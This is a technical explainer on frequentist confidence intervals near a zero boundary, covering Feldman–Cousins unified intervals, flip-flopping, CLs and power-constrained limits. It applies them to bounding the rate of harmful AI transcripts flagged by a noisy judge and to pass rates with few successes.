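Because μ_up and b appear only as a sum, the evaluator can solve for the total expected number of flags and then subtract 3. With no flags, the condition is e^(−total) = 0.10, so the total is 2.30 and the upper limit is 2.30 − 3 = −0.70. Since μ can't be negative, the interval is empty. With one flag, the total is 3.89 and the limit is 0.89.

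| Flags n | Chance of n flags if μ = 0 | 90% upper limit on μ | 95% upper limit on μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | empty (−0.70) | empty (−0.004) |
| 1 | 14.9% | 0.89 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 2.32 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 22.4% | 3.68 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 16.8% | 4.99 | 6.15 |

The limit of 0.89 after one flag is also hard to believe. A perfect judge, with no false alarms, that flagged nothing in 1,000 transcripts would give a 90% upper limit of 2.30. The noisier judge's limit is less than half that, even though it flagged more. In *The Statistical Analysis of Gaussian and Poisson Signals Near Physical Boundaries*, Mandelkern and Schultz make the same complaint about physics, where a poorer experiment can produce a much smaller upper limit.

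More data can even make the limit worse. In an example from *Another Look at Confidence Intervals*, a detector is expected to record 9 background events in a year but happens to record only 5 events, which gives a 90% upper limit of 0.27 signal events per year. If the second year brings the expected 9 events, the limit rises to 1.06 per year. The first limit was low because the background count happened to be low, and adding a typical year reduces the effect of that chance shortfall.

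If the judge flagged nothing, the evaluator knows that it raised no false alarms in this run, however many it raises on average. The formula for the limit at zero flags leaves out this fact and uses only the average, because the formula describes how often such a result would occur over many runs.

Intervals can also come out empty for measurements that follow a normal distribution. Let x be the measured value in units of its standard error, and suppose the true value μ cannot be negative. The 90% upper limit is x + 1.28 and the 95% limit is x + 1.64. Feldman and Cousins give the example of x = −1.8, where the 90% limit is −0.52, so the interval is empty. The 95% limit is −0.16, so that interval is empty too. A model that got 17 of 100 four-option questions right would be in about this position, because 17 is 1.8 standard errors below the 25 expected from guessing.

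### Why coverage survives an empty interval

An empty interval always misses the true value, but a 90% procedure can miss in 10% of cases. Suppose μ is 0 and the measurement is normal. Then x falls below −1.28 in 10% of experiments, which makes the interval empty. In the other 90%, the interval runs from 0 to a positive limit and contains the true value, so coverage is exactly 90%.

The procedure could not have 90% coverage at μ = 0 without empty intervals, because any interval that starts at 0 contains 0 and only an empty one can miss it. In the judge example, the interval is empty 5.0% of the time when μ = 0, so coverage is 95.0% rather than 90% because flags come in whole numbers.

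None of this helps someone whose interval is empty. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, illustrates the problem with a betting game that the statistician Robert Buehler introduced in 1959. After each experiment, Peter asserts that μ is at most x + 1.64. Since this is a 95% procedure, he should be willing to offer odds of 19 to 1 that he is right. Paula sees the same data, bets against him only when x is below −1.64, and wins every bet. She would also profit in the long run by betting whenever x is negative, because she would win at least 10% of those bets and needs only 5% to break even.

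Peter's assertions are correct 95% of the time overall, but anyone who looks at x can tell that some are less reliable. Very short intervals, such as the one that ends at 0.89 after a single flag, therefore have the same problem as empty ones.

An empty interval gives some information about the assumptions, because it means that the data fit badly with every possible value of μ, including zero. For the evaluator with no flags, either an event with a 5% probability occurred or the judge raises fewer than three false alarms per 1,000 transcripts from this model, so measuring the false-alarm rate again would be sensible. Feldman and Cousins object that the standard method ties this check on the assumptions to the confidence level chosen for the interval. With no flags and b = 3, the 99% upper limit is 1.61, so raising the confidence level is enough to remove the apparent contradiction.

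One simple repair physicists tried was to report an upper limit of zero in place of an empty interval. In the judge example, someone with an unlucky run would then claim that the model never produces harmful transcripts. A more common repair was to treat negative measurements as zero, so that the 95% limit never falls below 1.64. Coverage is then 100% for every true value below 1.64, and the limit is looser than a 95% limit needs to be. For the judge, this would mean treating any result below three flags as three, which gives a 90% limit of 3.68. Cousins agrees with the physicists who thought the problem was too fundamental to fix with a minimum value. *Setting confidence intervals for bounded parameters*, Mandelkern's review for statisticians, likewise describes Neyman's classical procedure as "arguably unsatisfactory" in this situation.

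### Choosing the interval after seeing the result

Evaluators often report a low score as "below X%", since the upper limit is the interesting number when a model has hardly ever succeeded, and a higher score with an error bar on each side. If they choose between these two kinds of interval after seeing the score, the reported intervals can be wrong more often than if they always used either kind.

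Feldman and Cousins use the term "flip-flopping" for choosing the type of interval after seeing the measurement. They imagine a Physicist X who reports a 90% upper limit if the measurement is less than 3 standard errors above zero, and a 90% central interval if it is more. If the true value is μ = 2, the coverage of this policy is the probability of getting a measurement for which Physicist X reports an interval that contains 2.

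1. A measurement below 3 gives an upper limit of x + 1.28. This is at least 2 if x is at least 0.72.
2. A measurement above 3 gives a central interval from x − 1.64 to x + 1.64. This contains 2 if x is no more than 3.64.
3. The acceptance region for μ = 2 therefore runs from 0.72 to 3.64, or from μ − 1.28 to μ + 1.64.

The measurement falls below this region with probability 10%, the error rate of the upper limit, and above it with probability 5%, the high-side error rate of the central interval. Physicist X's intervals therefore cover the true value 85% of the time instead of 90%.

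The same region applies as long as its upper end, μ + 1.64, is at or above the switching point of 3 and its lower end, μ − 1.28, is at or below it. Coverage is therefore 85% for μ between 1.36 and 4.28. It then rises back to 90% by μ = 4.64, where nearly all the measurements that matter lead to central intervals. An evaluator who switched at 2 standard errors instead of 3 would have the same loss of coverage, but for true values between 0.36 and 3.28.

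At the 95% level, the upper limit is x + 1.64 and the central interval is x ± 1.96. The acceptance region runs from μ − 1.64 to μ + 1.96, which leaves out 5% below and 2.5% above. Coverage is 92.5% for true values between 1.04 and 4.64. In general, flip-flopping can raise the error rate from α to

α + α/2 = 1.5α.

*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* derives the same maximum differently. It considers a true value exactly at the switching point, where the higher half of measurements lead to a central interval and the lower half to an upper limit. The central interval is wrong with probability α in the higher half, and the upper limit is wrong with probability 2α in the lower half, so the average error probability is 1.5α. At the 99% level, coverage would drop to 98.5%.

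This loss of coverage also occurs with ordinary pass rates. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials and uses 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, reporting the one-sided limit ("below 13.9%") after 0 successes and the central interval after any other result. If the true rate is 15%, the model fails all 20 trials with probability 3.9%, and the reported limit is then too low. It succeeds 7 or more times with probability 2.2%, and the central interval is then entirely above 15%. Coverage is therefore 93.9%, although Clopper–Pearson intervals are supposed to guarantee at least 95%. Always reporting the central interval would give 97.8% coverage at this true rate, because the interval after 0 successes would extend to 16.8%.

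Flip-flopping does not make the upper end of the interval too low more often than α allows. The extra errors come from intervals that are entirely above the true score, so a decision to clear a model on its one-sided upper limit keeps its promised error rate. The damage is to the claim that the published intervals contain the true score 95% of the time, which matters to anyone who compares models or combines results from several evaluations. (Deciding after the test whether to claim that a score is above or below a threshold is a related form of flip-flopping.)

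*Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* argues that the 85% should not count as a violation of coverage. Each type of interval has its stated coverage when used alone, and that coverage isn't claimed for a mixture of the two. But readers of a published "90%" interval will expect it to be right 90% of the time, and they usually can't tell whether its author would have chosen another type after a different result.

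An easy fix from the same paper is to pair a 90% central interval with a 95% upper limit. The top of a 90% central interval is already a 95% upper limit, so switching between the two no longer changes the upper end. Errors on each side are then at most 5%, and total coverage is at least 90%. An evaluator who uses 95% error bars would pair them with a 97.5% upper limit. After 20 failures in 20 trials, they would report "below 16.8%" rather than "below 13.9%". The 13.9% limit is still valid if the evaluator decided before the test to report an upper limit whatever the result.

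This fix does not prevent empty intervals. The 95% upper limit of x + 1.64 is still negative when x is below −1.64, and the 95% interval for the judge with no flags is still empty. Feldman and Cousins designed their unified intervals to remove both faults with a single rule.

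## Unified intervals: the Feldman–Cousins construction

Neyman's construction lets the evaluator choose which results count as compatible with each candidate true score, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the data. In 1998, Feldman and Cousins proposed ranking the possible results by the ratio of each result's probability under the candidate score to its highest probability under any possible score, and accepting the highest-ranked results first. The resulting intervals are never empty, and they change from upper limits to two-sided intervals without the evaluator having to choose between the two.

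### The algorithm

A 90% unified interval takes five steps.

1. Fix a candidate true score μ and compute the probability P(x | μ) of every possible result x.
2. For each x, find the allowed value of μ that makes that result most probable. Call it μ_best.
3. Divide the first probability by the second: R = P(x | μ) / P(x | μ_best).
4. Add results to the acceptance region in falling order of R, until their total probability under μ is at least 90%.
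5. Repeat this for every candidate μ. The interval consists of the candidates whose regions contain the observed result.

Statisticians call the probability of a fixed result, as a function of the true score, the likelihood, so R is a likelihood ratio. It equals 1 when the candidate makes the result as probable as any allowed value does, and it is close to 0 when another allowed value makes the result far more probable.

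The judge from the previous section raises an expected b = 3 false alarms per 1,000 transcripts, so the number of flags n has mean μ + 3. The best-fitting allowed value of μ is n − 3, or 0 if n is below 3. Feldman and Cousins work through the candidate μ = 0.5 with the same background.

| Flags n | Probability if μ = 0.5 | μ_best | Probability if μ = μ_best | Ratio R | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
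| 0 | 3.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0.607 | 6 |
| 1 | 10.6% | 0 | 14.9% | 0.708 | 5 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.826 | 3 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.963 | 2 |
| 4 | 18.9% | 1 | 19.5% | 0.966 | 1 |
| 5 | 13.2% | 2 | 17.5% | 0.753 | 4 |
| 6 | 7.7% | 3 | 16.1% | 0.480 | 7 |
| 7 | 3.9% | 4 | 14.9% | 0.259 | left out |
| 8 | 1.7% | 5 | 14.0% | 0.121 | left out |

The first six results to enter the acceptance region for μ = 0.5 are 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 and 0 flags, with a total probability of 85.8%. That is less than 90%, so 6 flags also enters, which raises the total to 93.5%. The acceptance region is therefore 0 to 6 flags.

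The standard regions for μ = 0.5 instead accept 1 flag or more for a 90% upper limit, and 1 to 7 flags for a 90% central interval. Both leave out 0 flags because it is an improbably low result. The likelihood ratio region includes it because 0 flags is improbable under every allowed value of μ. Its probability is 3.0% if μ = 0.5 and only 5.0% if μ = 0, so observing it does little to distinguish the two values. A result of 7 flags is slightly more probable than 0 flags if μ = 0.5, but it would be almost four times as probable if μ were 4. *Neyman & Feldman-Cousins intervals for a simple problem with an unphysical region* justifies using a ratio on the general ground that a low probability is no reason to reject a candidate value if the result is hardly more probable under the best candidate.

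Ranking counts by plain probability can still produce empty intervals. Crow and Gardner used that ordering in 1959 to make acceptance regions as short as possible. With b = 3 and μ = 0, the plain version of their rule accepts 1 to 6 flags, with a total probability of 91.7%, and excludes 0 flags. Larger values of μ make 0 flags even less probable, so no acceptance region contains 0 and the interval for that count is empty.

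Coverage also depends on where step 4 stops. Feldman and Cousins include the result that takes the total to 90% or above, and any code for the method should do the same. *A Comparison of Limit Setting Methods for the On-Off Problem* (2015) gives a formula that stops just before the total passes the confidence level. At μ = 0.5, this would leave out the result of 6 flags and reduce coverage to 85.8%.

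### Why no interval is empty, and why the lower end leaves zero

Suppose the evaluator observes a result x, and let μ_best be the candidate value that fits x best. For μ_best, the ratio R at x is 1, the highest possible value. No other result can rank above x, so x enters the region for μ_best at the start. The interval for x therefore always contains μ_best.

Several results can tie for the highest ratio. If μ = 0 and b = 3, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 flags all have a ratio of 1, because μ = 0 is the allowed value that fits each of them best. Their total probability is 64.7%, so all four are included and more results are needed to reach the required probability.

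The same region determines when the interval stops including zero. After the four tied results, 4 flags comes next with a ratio of 0.860 and brings the total to 81.5%. Then 5 flags, with a ratio of 0.574, brings it to 91.6%, and the region is complete. An evaluator who sees 0 to 5 flags therefore gets an interval that starts at zero, which is an upper limit. One who sees 6 or more gets an interval with a positive lower end. (The text of the 1998 paper says that the lower end is zero up to 4 flags, but the paper's own table gives 5.)

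With 6 flags, the lower end of the interval is 0.15. At μ = 0.15, the results from 0 to 5 have a total probability of 90.02%. For slightly larger μ, the total falls below 90%, so the region must include 6 flags.

The evaluator therefore doesn't choose between an upper limit and a two-sided interval, so there is no flip-flopping to reduce coverage.

### The judge example, solved

The table compares the three kinds of 90% interval for the expected number of harmful transcripts per 1,000. The unified intervals come from the tables in the 1998 paper. Dividing the endpoints by 1,000 gives an interval for the rate per transcript.

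| Flags | Upper limit planned in advance | Central interval | Unified interval | Unified interval, as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | empty | 0 to 1.08 | 0% to 0.11% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.89 | 0 to 1.74 | 0 to 1.88 | 0% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0 to 3.68 | 0 to 4.75 | 0 to 4.42 | 0% to 0.44% |
| 5 | 0 to 6.27 | 0 to 7.51 | 0 to 6.99 | 0% to 0.70% |
| 6 | 0 to 7.53 | 0 to 8.84 | 0.15 to 8.47 | 0.015% to 0.85% |

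These intervals are for the model's long-run rate of harmful transcripts, not the number in this batch. If the judge never misses a harmful transcript and flags nothing, the batch contains none, but the model might still produce one in every 1,000 on average.

After 6 flags, the unified interval excludes zero and the central interval does not. When μ = 0, a central region may leave out at most 5% of the probability at the high end, while the unified region may leave out the full 10% there. The unified interval can therefore exclude zero at a lower count, but 6 flags are still weak evidence, because a model that never produced a harmful transcript would get 6 or more 8.4% of the time from false alarms alone. Feldman and Cousins point out that nobody has to claim a discovery just because a 90% interval excludes zero.

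The example assumes the judge misses nothing. If it catches only 80% of harmful transcripts, μ is the expected number it catches, and the evaluator has to divide both ends of the interval by 0.8. The interval after 6 flags then becomes 0.19 to 10.6 harmful transcripts per 1,000. Feldman and Cousins recommend publishing the inputs along with the interval, so that readers can try other methods or combine results. For a judge, these would be the number of flags, the expected number of false alarms, the number of transcripts and the share of harmful transcripts the judge catches.

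### Normal measurements

Now suppose that the measurement x follows a normal distribution with a standard error of 1 around a true value μ that can't be negative. The best-fitting value is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The ratio is

R = exp(−(x − μ)²/2) for x ≥ 0,

R = exp(xμ − μ²/2) for x < 0.

Since x is continuous, the region can have a probability of exactly 90%. The ratio is the same at the region's two endpoints, x₁ and x₂, as *On frequentist confidence intervals in a non-Gaussian regime* (2025) notes for continuous data in general.

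If μ is 1.64 or more, both ends of the region are at or above zero, where R is symmetric around μ. The region is then μ − 1.64 to μ + 1.64, the same as for a central interval. Below 1.64 the lower end is negative, and setting the two ratios equal gives

x₂ = μ + √(μ² − 2μx₁).

For μ = 0.81, the region from −1.00 to 2.32 satisfies this equation and has a probability of 90%. It leaves out about 3.5% at the bottom and 6.6% at the top, while a central region would leave out 5% at each end. As μ approaches zero, the share left out at the bottom falls to zero. At μ = 0, every negative x has a ratio of 1, so the region includes them all and extends to 1.28, which a measurement exceeds 10% of the time. The lower end of the confidence interval is therefore zero for every measurement up to 1.28 and positive above it.

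| Measurement x | Upper limit planned in advance | Central interval | Unified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | empty | empty | 0 to 0.40 |
| −1 | 0 to 0.28 | 0 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 0 | 0 to 1.28 | 0 to 1.64 | 0 to 1.64 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.28 | 0 to 2.64 | 0 to 2.64 |
| 2 | 0 to 3.28 | 0.36 to 3.64 | 0.58 to 3.64 |
| 3 | 0 to 4.28 | 1.36 to 4.64 | 1.37 to 4.64 |

The unified and central intervals agree far from zero, as the plots in *The Power of Confidence Intervals* (Giunti and Laveder, 2000) also show. The model that got 17 of 100 four-option questions right had an empty ordinary interval, but its 90% unified interval runs from 0 to 0.44 standard errors. One standard error is about 5.8 percentage points of the score corrected for guessing, so the interval is 0% to about 2.5%.

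When the measurement is exactly zero, the unified 90% upper limit is 1.64, the same as the ordinary 95% limit. Feldman and Cousins accept this looser limit as necessary to repair the undercoverage from flip-flopping. An evaluator who had committed beforehand to report an upper limit whatever the result could have reported a 90% limit of 1.28. That commitment seems worth making when a test's only purpose is to decide whether a model is safe enough, because the decision doesn't require the lower end of the interval.

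### Pass rates

The method also works for a plain pass rate. The best-fitting value after k successes in n trials is k/n, which is always between 0 and 1. The counting factors in the binomial formula cancel, leaving

R = θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

If k is 0, the denominator is 1 and the ratio is simply (1 − θ)ⁿ.

Suppose a model fails all ten of its attempts, and the evaluator wants a 90% interval for its success rate. The upper end of the interval is the rate at which 0 successes drops out of the acceptance region. The next table lists the possible results in the order they enter the region, for one candidate rate below the upper end and one above it.

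| Successes in 10 | Ratio at θ = 21% | Running total | Ratio at θ = 22% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 30.1% | 0.988 | 29.8% |
| 3 | 0.800 | 51.4% | 0.841 | 52.3% |
| 1 | 0.650 | 76.6% | 0.607 | 75.8% |
| 4 | 0.396 | 86.5% | 0.442 | 86.9% |
| 5 | 0.129 | 89.7% | 0.152 | 90.6% |
| 0 | 0.095 | 99.2% | 0.083 | left out |

At θ = 0.21, the total probability of 1 to 5 successes is just under 90%, so the acceptance region must also include 0. At θ = 0.22, those results reach 90% without it. The region changes from 0–5 to 1–5 at θ = 0.213, so the unified interval for 0 successes runs from 0% to 21.3%.

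| Upper end of the interval | 0 of 10, at 90% | 0 of 20, at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit planned in advance | 20.6% | 13.9% |
| Unified interval | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| Central interval (Clopper–Pearson) | 25.9% | 16.8% |

No interval with guaranteed coverage can end below the planned limit, but the unified interval ends only slightly above it and is much shorter than the central interval. When there are no successes in a large number of trials n, the 95% unified interval ends at about 3.09/n, compared with 3/n from the rule of three.

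Any success puts the lower end of the interval above zero, because a model with a true pass rate of 0% never succeeds. After 1 success in 10 attempts, the 90% unified interval starts at 1.0% and the central interval at 0.5%.

In the normal case, the upper end of a 90% unified interval falls below the true value at most 5% of the time. With ten trials, it can do so more often. A model with a true pass rate just above 21.3% fails all ten 9.1% of the time, and the interval then ends below the true rate. This is within the 10% error rate of a 90% interval, but an evaluator who uses only the upper end to clear a model should not treat it as a 95% limit.

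*Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (Ranucci, 2009) compares the ordering rules for ten trials at 68.27% confidence, the level physicists use for one standard error. The likelihood-ratio intervals were shorter than Clopper–Pearson's for every result except 3 and 7 successes, and much shorter at 0 and 10, where a safety evaluator would most want an improvement. Crow and Gardner's intervals were no shorter than Clopper–Pearson's at either of those two results. With 100 trials, the likelihood-ratio intervals were shorter than Clopper–Pearson's for every result.

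Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, recommend that evaluators who want guaranteed coverage use Clopper–Pearson if they also want a central interval, and the likelihood-ratio construction if they don't need one. They prefer the latter to other non-central methods because it extends to problems with several unknowns, where methods designed specifically for pass rates may not apply.

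Many statistical packages offer a quicker "likelihood-ratio interval", which differs from the Feldman–Cousins interval. It keeps every θ for which −2 ln R is at most 2.71, a cut-off that is correct for large samples far from a boundary. After 0 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 0% to 12.7%. A model with a true pass rate of 13% would fail all ten trials 25% of the time, so this upper end is much too low for 90% confidence. Cousins and colleagues found that the likelihood-ratio interval undercovers when there are few trials.

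### Grids and gaps

A computer can only test a finite list of candidate values of μ. For counts, Feldman and Cousins tested values from 0 to 50 in steps of 0.005, which is fine enough to compute the interval endpoints to within 0.01. For normal measurements, they used steps of 0.001.

Whole-number counts cause two irregularities. The first is that the accepted candidates can have a gap. If b = 3.5 and the judge flags nothing, the 90% regions contain this result for μ from 0 to 0.75 and again from 1.03 to 1.06. Between 0.75 and 1.03, the results from 1 to 7 flags all rank above 0 flags and have a total probability of at least 90%, so the region leaves out 0 flags. Just above 1.03, their total falls below 90% and the region includes 0 flags again. Feldman and Cousins fill such gaps by reporting everything from the lowest accepted candidate to the highest, here 0 to 1.06, which can only increase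 coverage.

The other irregularity is that the upper end can rise when the background rises. With no flags, the ranking alone gives an upper end of 0.95 for b = 3 but 1.06 for b = 3.5. More expected background should leave less room for a real effect, so Feldman and Cousins lengthen the interval where needed to stop the upper end from rising with b. The ranking gives 1.08 at a background of about 3.45, so the published limit for b = 3 is also 1.08. An evaluator who codes the five steps without this adjustment will get 0.95 for the judge with no flags. This is still a valid 90% limit for a known background of 3, but it won't match the published table.

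### When other quantities are uncertain

So far we have treated the judge's false-alarm rate as known. Usually, though, an evaluator has only an estimate of it from a calibration run, and the share of harmful transcripts that the judge catches is also uncertain. Physicists use the term nuisance parameters for such quantities, which affect the result but aren't the quantity of interest.

The original method gives no rule for handling them. *The Profiled Feldman–Cousins technique for confidence interval construction* (Acero, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) describes the solution used by NOvA, an experiment that studies how neutrinos change from one type to another. For the judge, it would work as follows.

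1. Fix a candidate μ, and find the false-alarm rate that best fits the calibration and test results together if that μ is true.
2. Simulate thousands of calibration runs and test runs with this μ and this false-alarm rate.
3. In each simulation, compute −2 ln R. The numerator of R is now the highest likelihood that any false-alarm rate gives with μ held fixed, and the denominator is the highest likelihood with both free to vary within their allowed ranges.
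4. Find the cut-off that 90% of the simulated values stay below.
5. Compute the same quantity for the real data, and keep μ if it is below the cut-off.

A large value of −2 ln R means a small ratio. Step 4 sets the edge of the acceptance region by simulation instead of by adding up probabilities. Simulation is necessary because the standard cut-off can be badly wrong. Feldman and Cousins tested it on a simplified neutrino experiment with two unknown quantities. The standard 90% cut-off is 4.61, but the correct one varied from about 2.4 to 6.6 depending on the true values of those quantities. Using 4.61 throughout, without restricting the fit to allowed values, gave coverage between about 76% and 94%.

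Acero and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee correct coverage for every value of the nuisance parameters. Their simulations use only the best-fitting false-alarm rate for each candidate, and the true rate may differ. The computation can also be slow, because each simulated experiment needs its own fits. *Under-coverage in high-statistics counting experiments with finite MC samples* (2024) used a simplified version for its coverage tests because the full procedure would have taken too long. A judge experiment has only a few counts, so two million simulations (10,000 at each of 200 candidate values) should be manageable on an ordinary computer.

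Another approach averages the probability of each result over the plausible values of the background before ranking the results. The method is partly Bayesian because the evaluator must specify how plausible each value is. *Likelihood ratio intervals with Bayesian treatment of uncertainties* reports that when the count is far below the expected background, the intervals tend to get shorter as the uncertainty about the background grows. An evaluator who knew less about the judge's false alarms could then report a tighter limit on the model's harmful outputs.

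### Checking the assumptions separately

Unified intervals are never empty, so an evaluator can't rely on an empty interval to reveal faulty assumptions and needs a separate check. Feldman and Cousins recommend computing the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one, assuming the true value is the best-fitting allowed value. When the result is below the expected background, that value is μ = 0.

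For the judge with b = 3, the probability of no flags is 5.0%, and the probability of at most one flag is 19.9%. Neither is low enough to cast serious doubt on the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator had expected 5 false alarms, the probability of no flags would be 0.7%. The 90% unified interval would look ordinary, at 0 to 0.98, but it would be sensible to recalibrate the judge before relying on it. Feldman and Cousins italicize an interval in their tables when the probability of a count that low is below 1%. For the model with 17 correct answers out of 100, the probability of a score that low from random guessing is 3.8%.

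The evaluator can now choose the confidence level and the warning level independently, for example a 90% interval and a warning at 1%. The likelihood ratio separates the two because its denominator reflects how badly the result fits even the best-fitting allowed value. If the judge flags nothing, P(0 | μ)/P(0 | 0) equals e^(−μ) for any background, because the probability of seeing no false alarms cancels.

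The background still affects the interval because it changes the probabilities and ranks of the other results. When there are no flags, the 90% upper limit falls from 2.44 with no background to 1.08 with b = 3. This drop is the most criticized feature of unified intervals.

Most known uses of the method are in particle physics, where *Feldman-Cousins Confidence Levels* (2011) describes likelihood-ratio ordering as a frequent choice. We have found no AI evaluation that reports unified intervals so far, though one may exist.

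## Objections to unified intervals, and the alternatives

When a judge flags nothing, the 90% unified upper limit is 2.44 harmful transcripts per 1,000 if no false alarms were expected, and 1.08 if three were expected. An evaluator whose judge is more prone to false alarms therefore reports a tighter limit from the same result. Physicists and statisticians have proposed several methods that avoid this, but each gives up something that unified intervals provide.

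### The background objection and the reply

Feldman and Cousins themselves asked why an experiment that records no events should get a tighter upper limit because it expected background, when there was certainly no background in that run. They also asked why a well-designed experiment with no expected background should have to report a looser limit than a poorly designed one that happened to record no events.

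Mandelkern and Schultz object more broadly to the intervals that improbable results produce. For a normal measurement three standard errors below zero, the 68% unified interval runs from 0 to 0.04. They argue that such an unlikely measurement can't be precise, and that the most probable measurement should give the shortest interval.

An evaluator can't expect to gain by choosing a noisy judge. If the model never produces harmful transcripts and the judge raises three false alarms on average, the limit is below 2.44 only after 0 or 1 flags, which happens 20% of the time, and is at least 3.04 otherwise. But a reader who sees only "below 1.08" can't tell that the limit is low because the judge happened to raise few false alarms.

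Feldman and Cousins reply that the objection treats the interval as a statement about how probable each true score is, given the data. A confidence interval depends only on how probable the data are, given each true score. With b = 3, the probability of zero flags is 5.0% if μ = 0 and 1.7% if μ = 1.08. The acceptance regions for larger μ can leave out a result this improbable and still reach 90%. Intervals built this way contain the true score at least 90% of the time, but this does not mean that this particular μ has a 90% probability of being below 1.08.

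That answers the charge that the method is invalid, but it doesn't help a reader decide what to conclude from a single result. Feldman and Cousins accept that scientists need degrees of belief to make decisions. To help them, they suggest also publishing the experiment's sensitivity when the count is below the expected background. The sensitivity is the average upper limit that the experiment would give if the effect were absent. In their example, an experiment with an expected background of 3.5 events that records 2 would report a 90% upper limit of 2.7 and a sensitivity of 4.6.

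The judge with b = 3 has a sensitivity of 4.42, found by weighting each published limit by the probability of its count when μ = 0. A judge with no false alarms would always flag nothing when μ = 0, so its sensitivity is 2.44, the limit for a count of zero. A lower sensitivity is better, so the sensitivities rank the two judges correctly even when the limits do not. Reporting "below 1.08, with a sensitivity of 4.42" also shows the reader that the count was unusually low.

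Mandelkern and Schultz object that this requires a second number and offers no better interval. Feldman and Cousins indeed give no rule for combining 1.08 and 4.42 into one conclusion. Sensitivity is still worth reporting with any kind of limit. An evaluator can calculate it before running the test to check whether the judge is good enough to be useful.

### Conditioning on the number of false alarms

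In 1999, Byron Roe and Michael Woodroofe proposed using the fact that a run can't contain more false alarms than flags. If the judge raises one flag, at most one was a false alarm. In that case, they calculate probabilities over hypothetical runs with at most one false alarm and apply the likelihood-ratio ranking to those probabilities.

With b = 3, three quarters of the runs with at most one false alarm have exactly one. After one flag, the count is therefore treated as a Poisson number of harmful transcripts plus a false alarm that is present with probability 75%. If there are no flags, there are no false alarms, so the calculation is the same as for a perfect judge and the 90% limit is 2.42 for any value of b. After one flag, the limit is about 2.9, compared with 1.88 for the unified interval.

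The drawback is worse coverage. Cousins (2000) tried the same idea on normal measurements in *Application of Conditioning to the Gaussian-with-Boundary Problem in the Unified Approach*, writing each measurement as the true value plus an error. Since the true value can't be negative, a measurement of −2 implies that the error was −2 or lower, and a measurement of 1 implies that it was 1 or lower.

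| Measurement x | Unified 90% interval | Conditioned 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.84 |
| −1 | 0 to 0.81 | 0 to 1.15 |
| 0 | 0 to 1.64 | 0 to 1.65 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.64 | 0.19 to 2.38 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 3.64 | 0.63 to 3.55 |

The limits for negative measurements are looser, as Roe and Woodroofe would want. But Cousins found that every positive measurement now gives a two-sided interval that excludes zero, which he called highly undesirable. If the true value is zero, half of all measurements are positive, so half of the nominal 90% intervals exclude the true value.

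The undercoverage surprised him because each interval has the right coverage within its own series of imagined runs. But these series overlap. A run with an error of −1 belongs to both the series for a measurement of 0 and the series for a measurement of 1, so correct coverage within each series doesn't guarantee correct coverage over all runs.

This problem is mostly hidden because counts are whole numbers. For the judge with b = 3, the conditioned interval, like the unified interval, still includes zero up to 5 flags. Mandelkern and Schultz note that one can repair the method by keeping its lower limits and adjusting its upper limits until every acceptance region has enough probability. Roe and Woodroofe themselves later proposed a Bayesian method instead.

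### CLs: dividing one tail probability by another

Physicists at CERN's LEP collider introduced a method called CLs, which later became common in searches for new particles. It applies only to upper limits. The ordinary method excludes a value μ if a count as low as the observed one would be improbable under μ. CLs first divides that probability by the probability of such a low count with no effect at all:

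CLs(μ) = P(N ≤ n | μ) / P(N ≤ n | 0).

The evaluator excludes μ only if this ratio is 10% or less, for a 90% limit.

Suppose the judge raises one flag. If μ = 2, the probability of at most one flag is 4.0%, so the ordinary method excludes 2. But that probability is only 19.9% even if μ = 0. CLs divides the first probability by the second, which gives 20%, and so keeps 2 in the interval. The reasoning is that a result that fits badly with every value of μ shouldn't count against one in particular.

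After no flags, the ratio is e^(−μ) and the limit is 2.30 for any background. After one flag, the limit falls from 3.89 with no background to 2.84 with b = 3, and approaches 2.30 as the background grows. This decrease is reasonable because the single flag is less likely to mark a harmful transcript when the judge raises more false alarms.

The formula also follows from conditioning. A run with at most n flags has at most n false alarms, so dividing by P(N ≤ n | 0) gives the probability of at most n flags among runs with at most n false alarms. Fraser, Reid and Wong, in *Inference for bounded parameters*, credit the physicist Günter Zech with proposing this for upper limits before Roe and Woodroofe extended conditioning to two-sided intervals.

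CLs limits overcover and never undercover, because the denominator is at most 1 and dividing by it can only make exclusion harder. For the judge, the limit is never below 2.30, so coverage is 100% for every true score up to that value. For normal measurements at the 90% level, coverage is 99.2% when the true value is one standard error above zero and 93.0% when it is two. Users of CLs accept the overcoverage to avoid excluding values that the experiment could hardly distinguish from zero.

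### Power-constrained limits

A power-constrained limit addresses the same problem more directly. The evaluator starts from the ordinary upper limit but does not exclude any value that the test had little chance of excluding.

1. For each candidate μ, calculate the probability that the ordinary method would exclude it if the true score were 0. This is the test's power against that candidate.
2. Choose a minimum power before the test, such as 50%.
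3. Find the smallest candidate that reaches the minimum.
4. Report the ordinary limit or this smallest candidate, whichever is higher.

With b = 3, the ordinary 90% method excludes μ = 2 after 0 or 1 flags, which has a probability of 19.9% if the true μ is 0. It excludes μ = 3 after 2 or fewer flags, which has a probability of 42.3% under the same assumption. This probability reaches 50% only for values above 3.68, which the method excludes even after 3 flags. The evaluator would therefore report an upper limit of 3.68 after 3 or fewer flags. In this example, the old repair of treating any count below the expected background as equal to it gives the same result.

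Coverage is 100% below 3.68 and the same as the ordinary method's above it, so a reader knows where the limits are conservative. The weakness is that the floor depends on the minimum power the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator chose 16% instead, the floor would drop to 0.89, and the limit for a judge that flagged nothing would be tighter than the unified method's.

### Changing the estimate or the ranking

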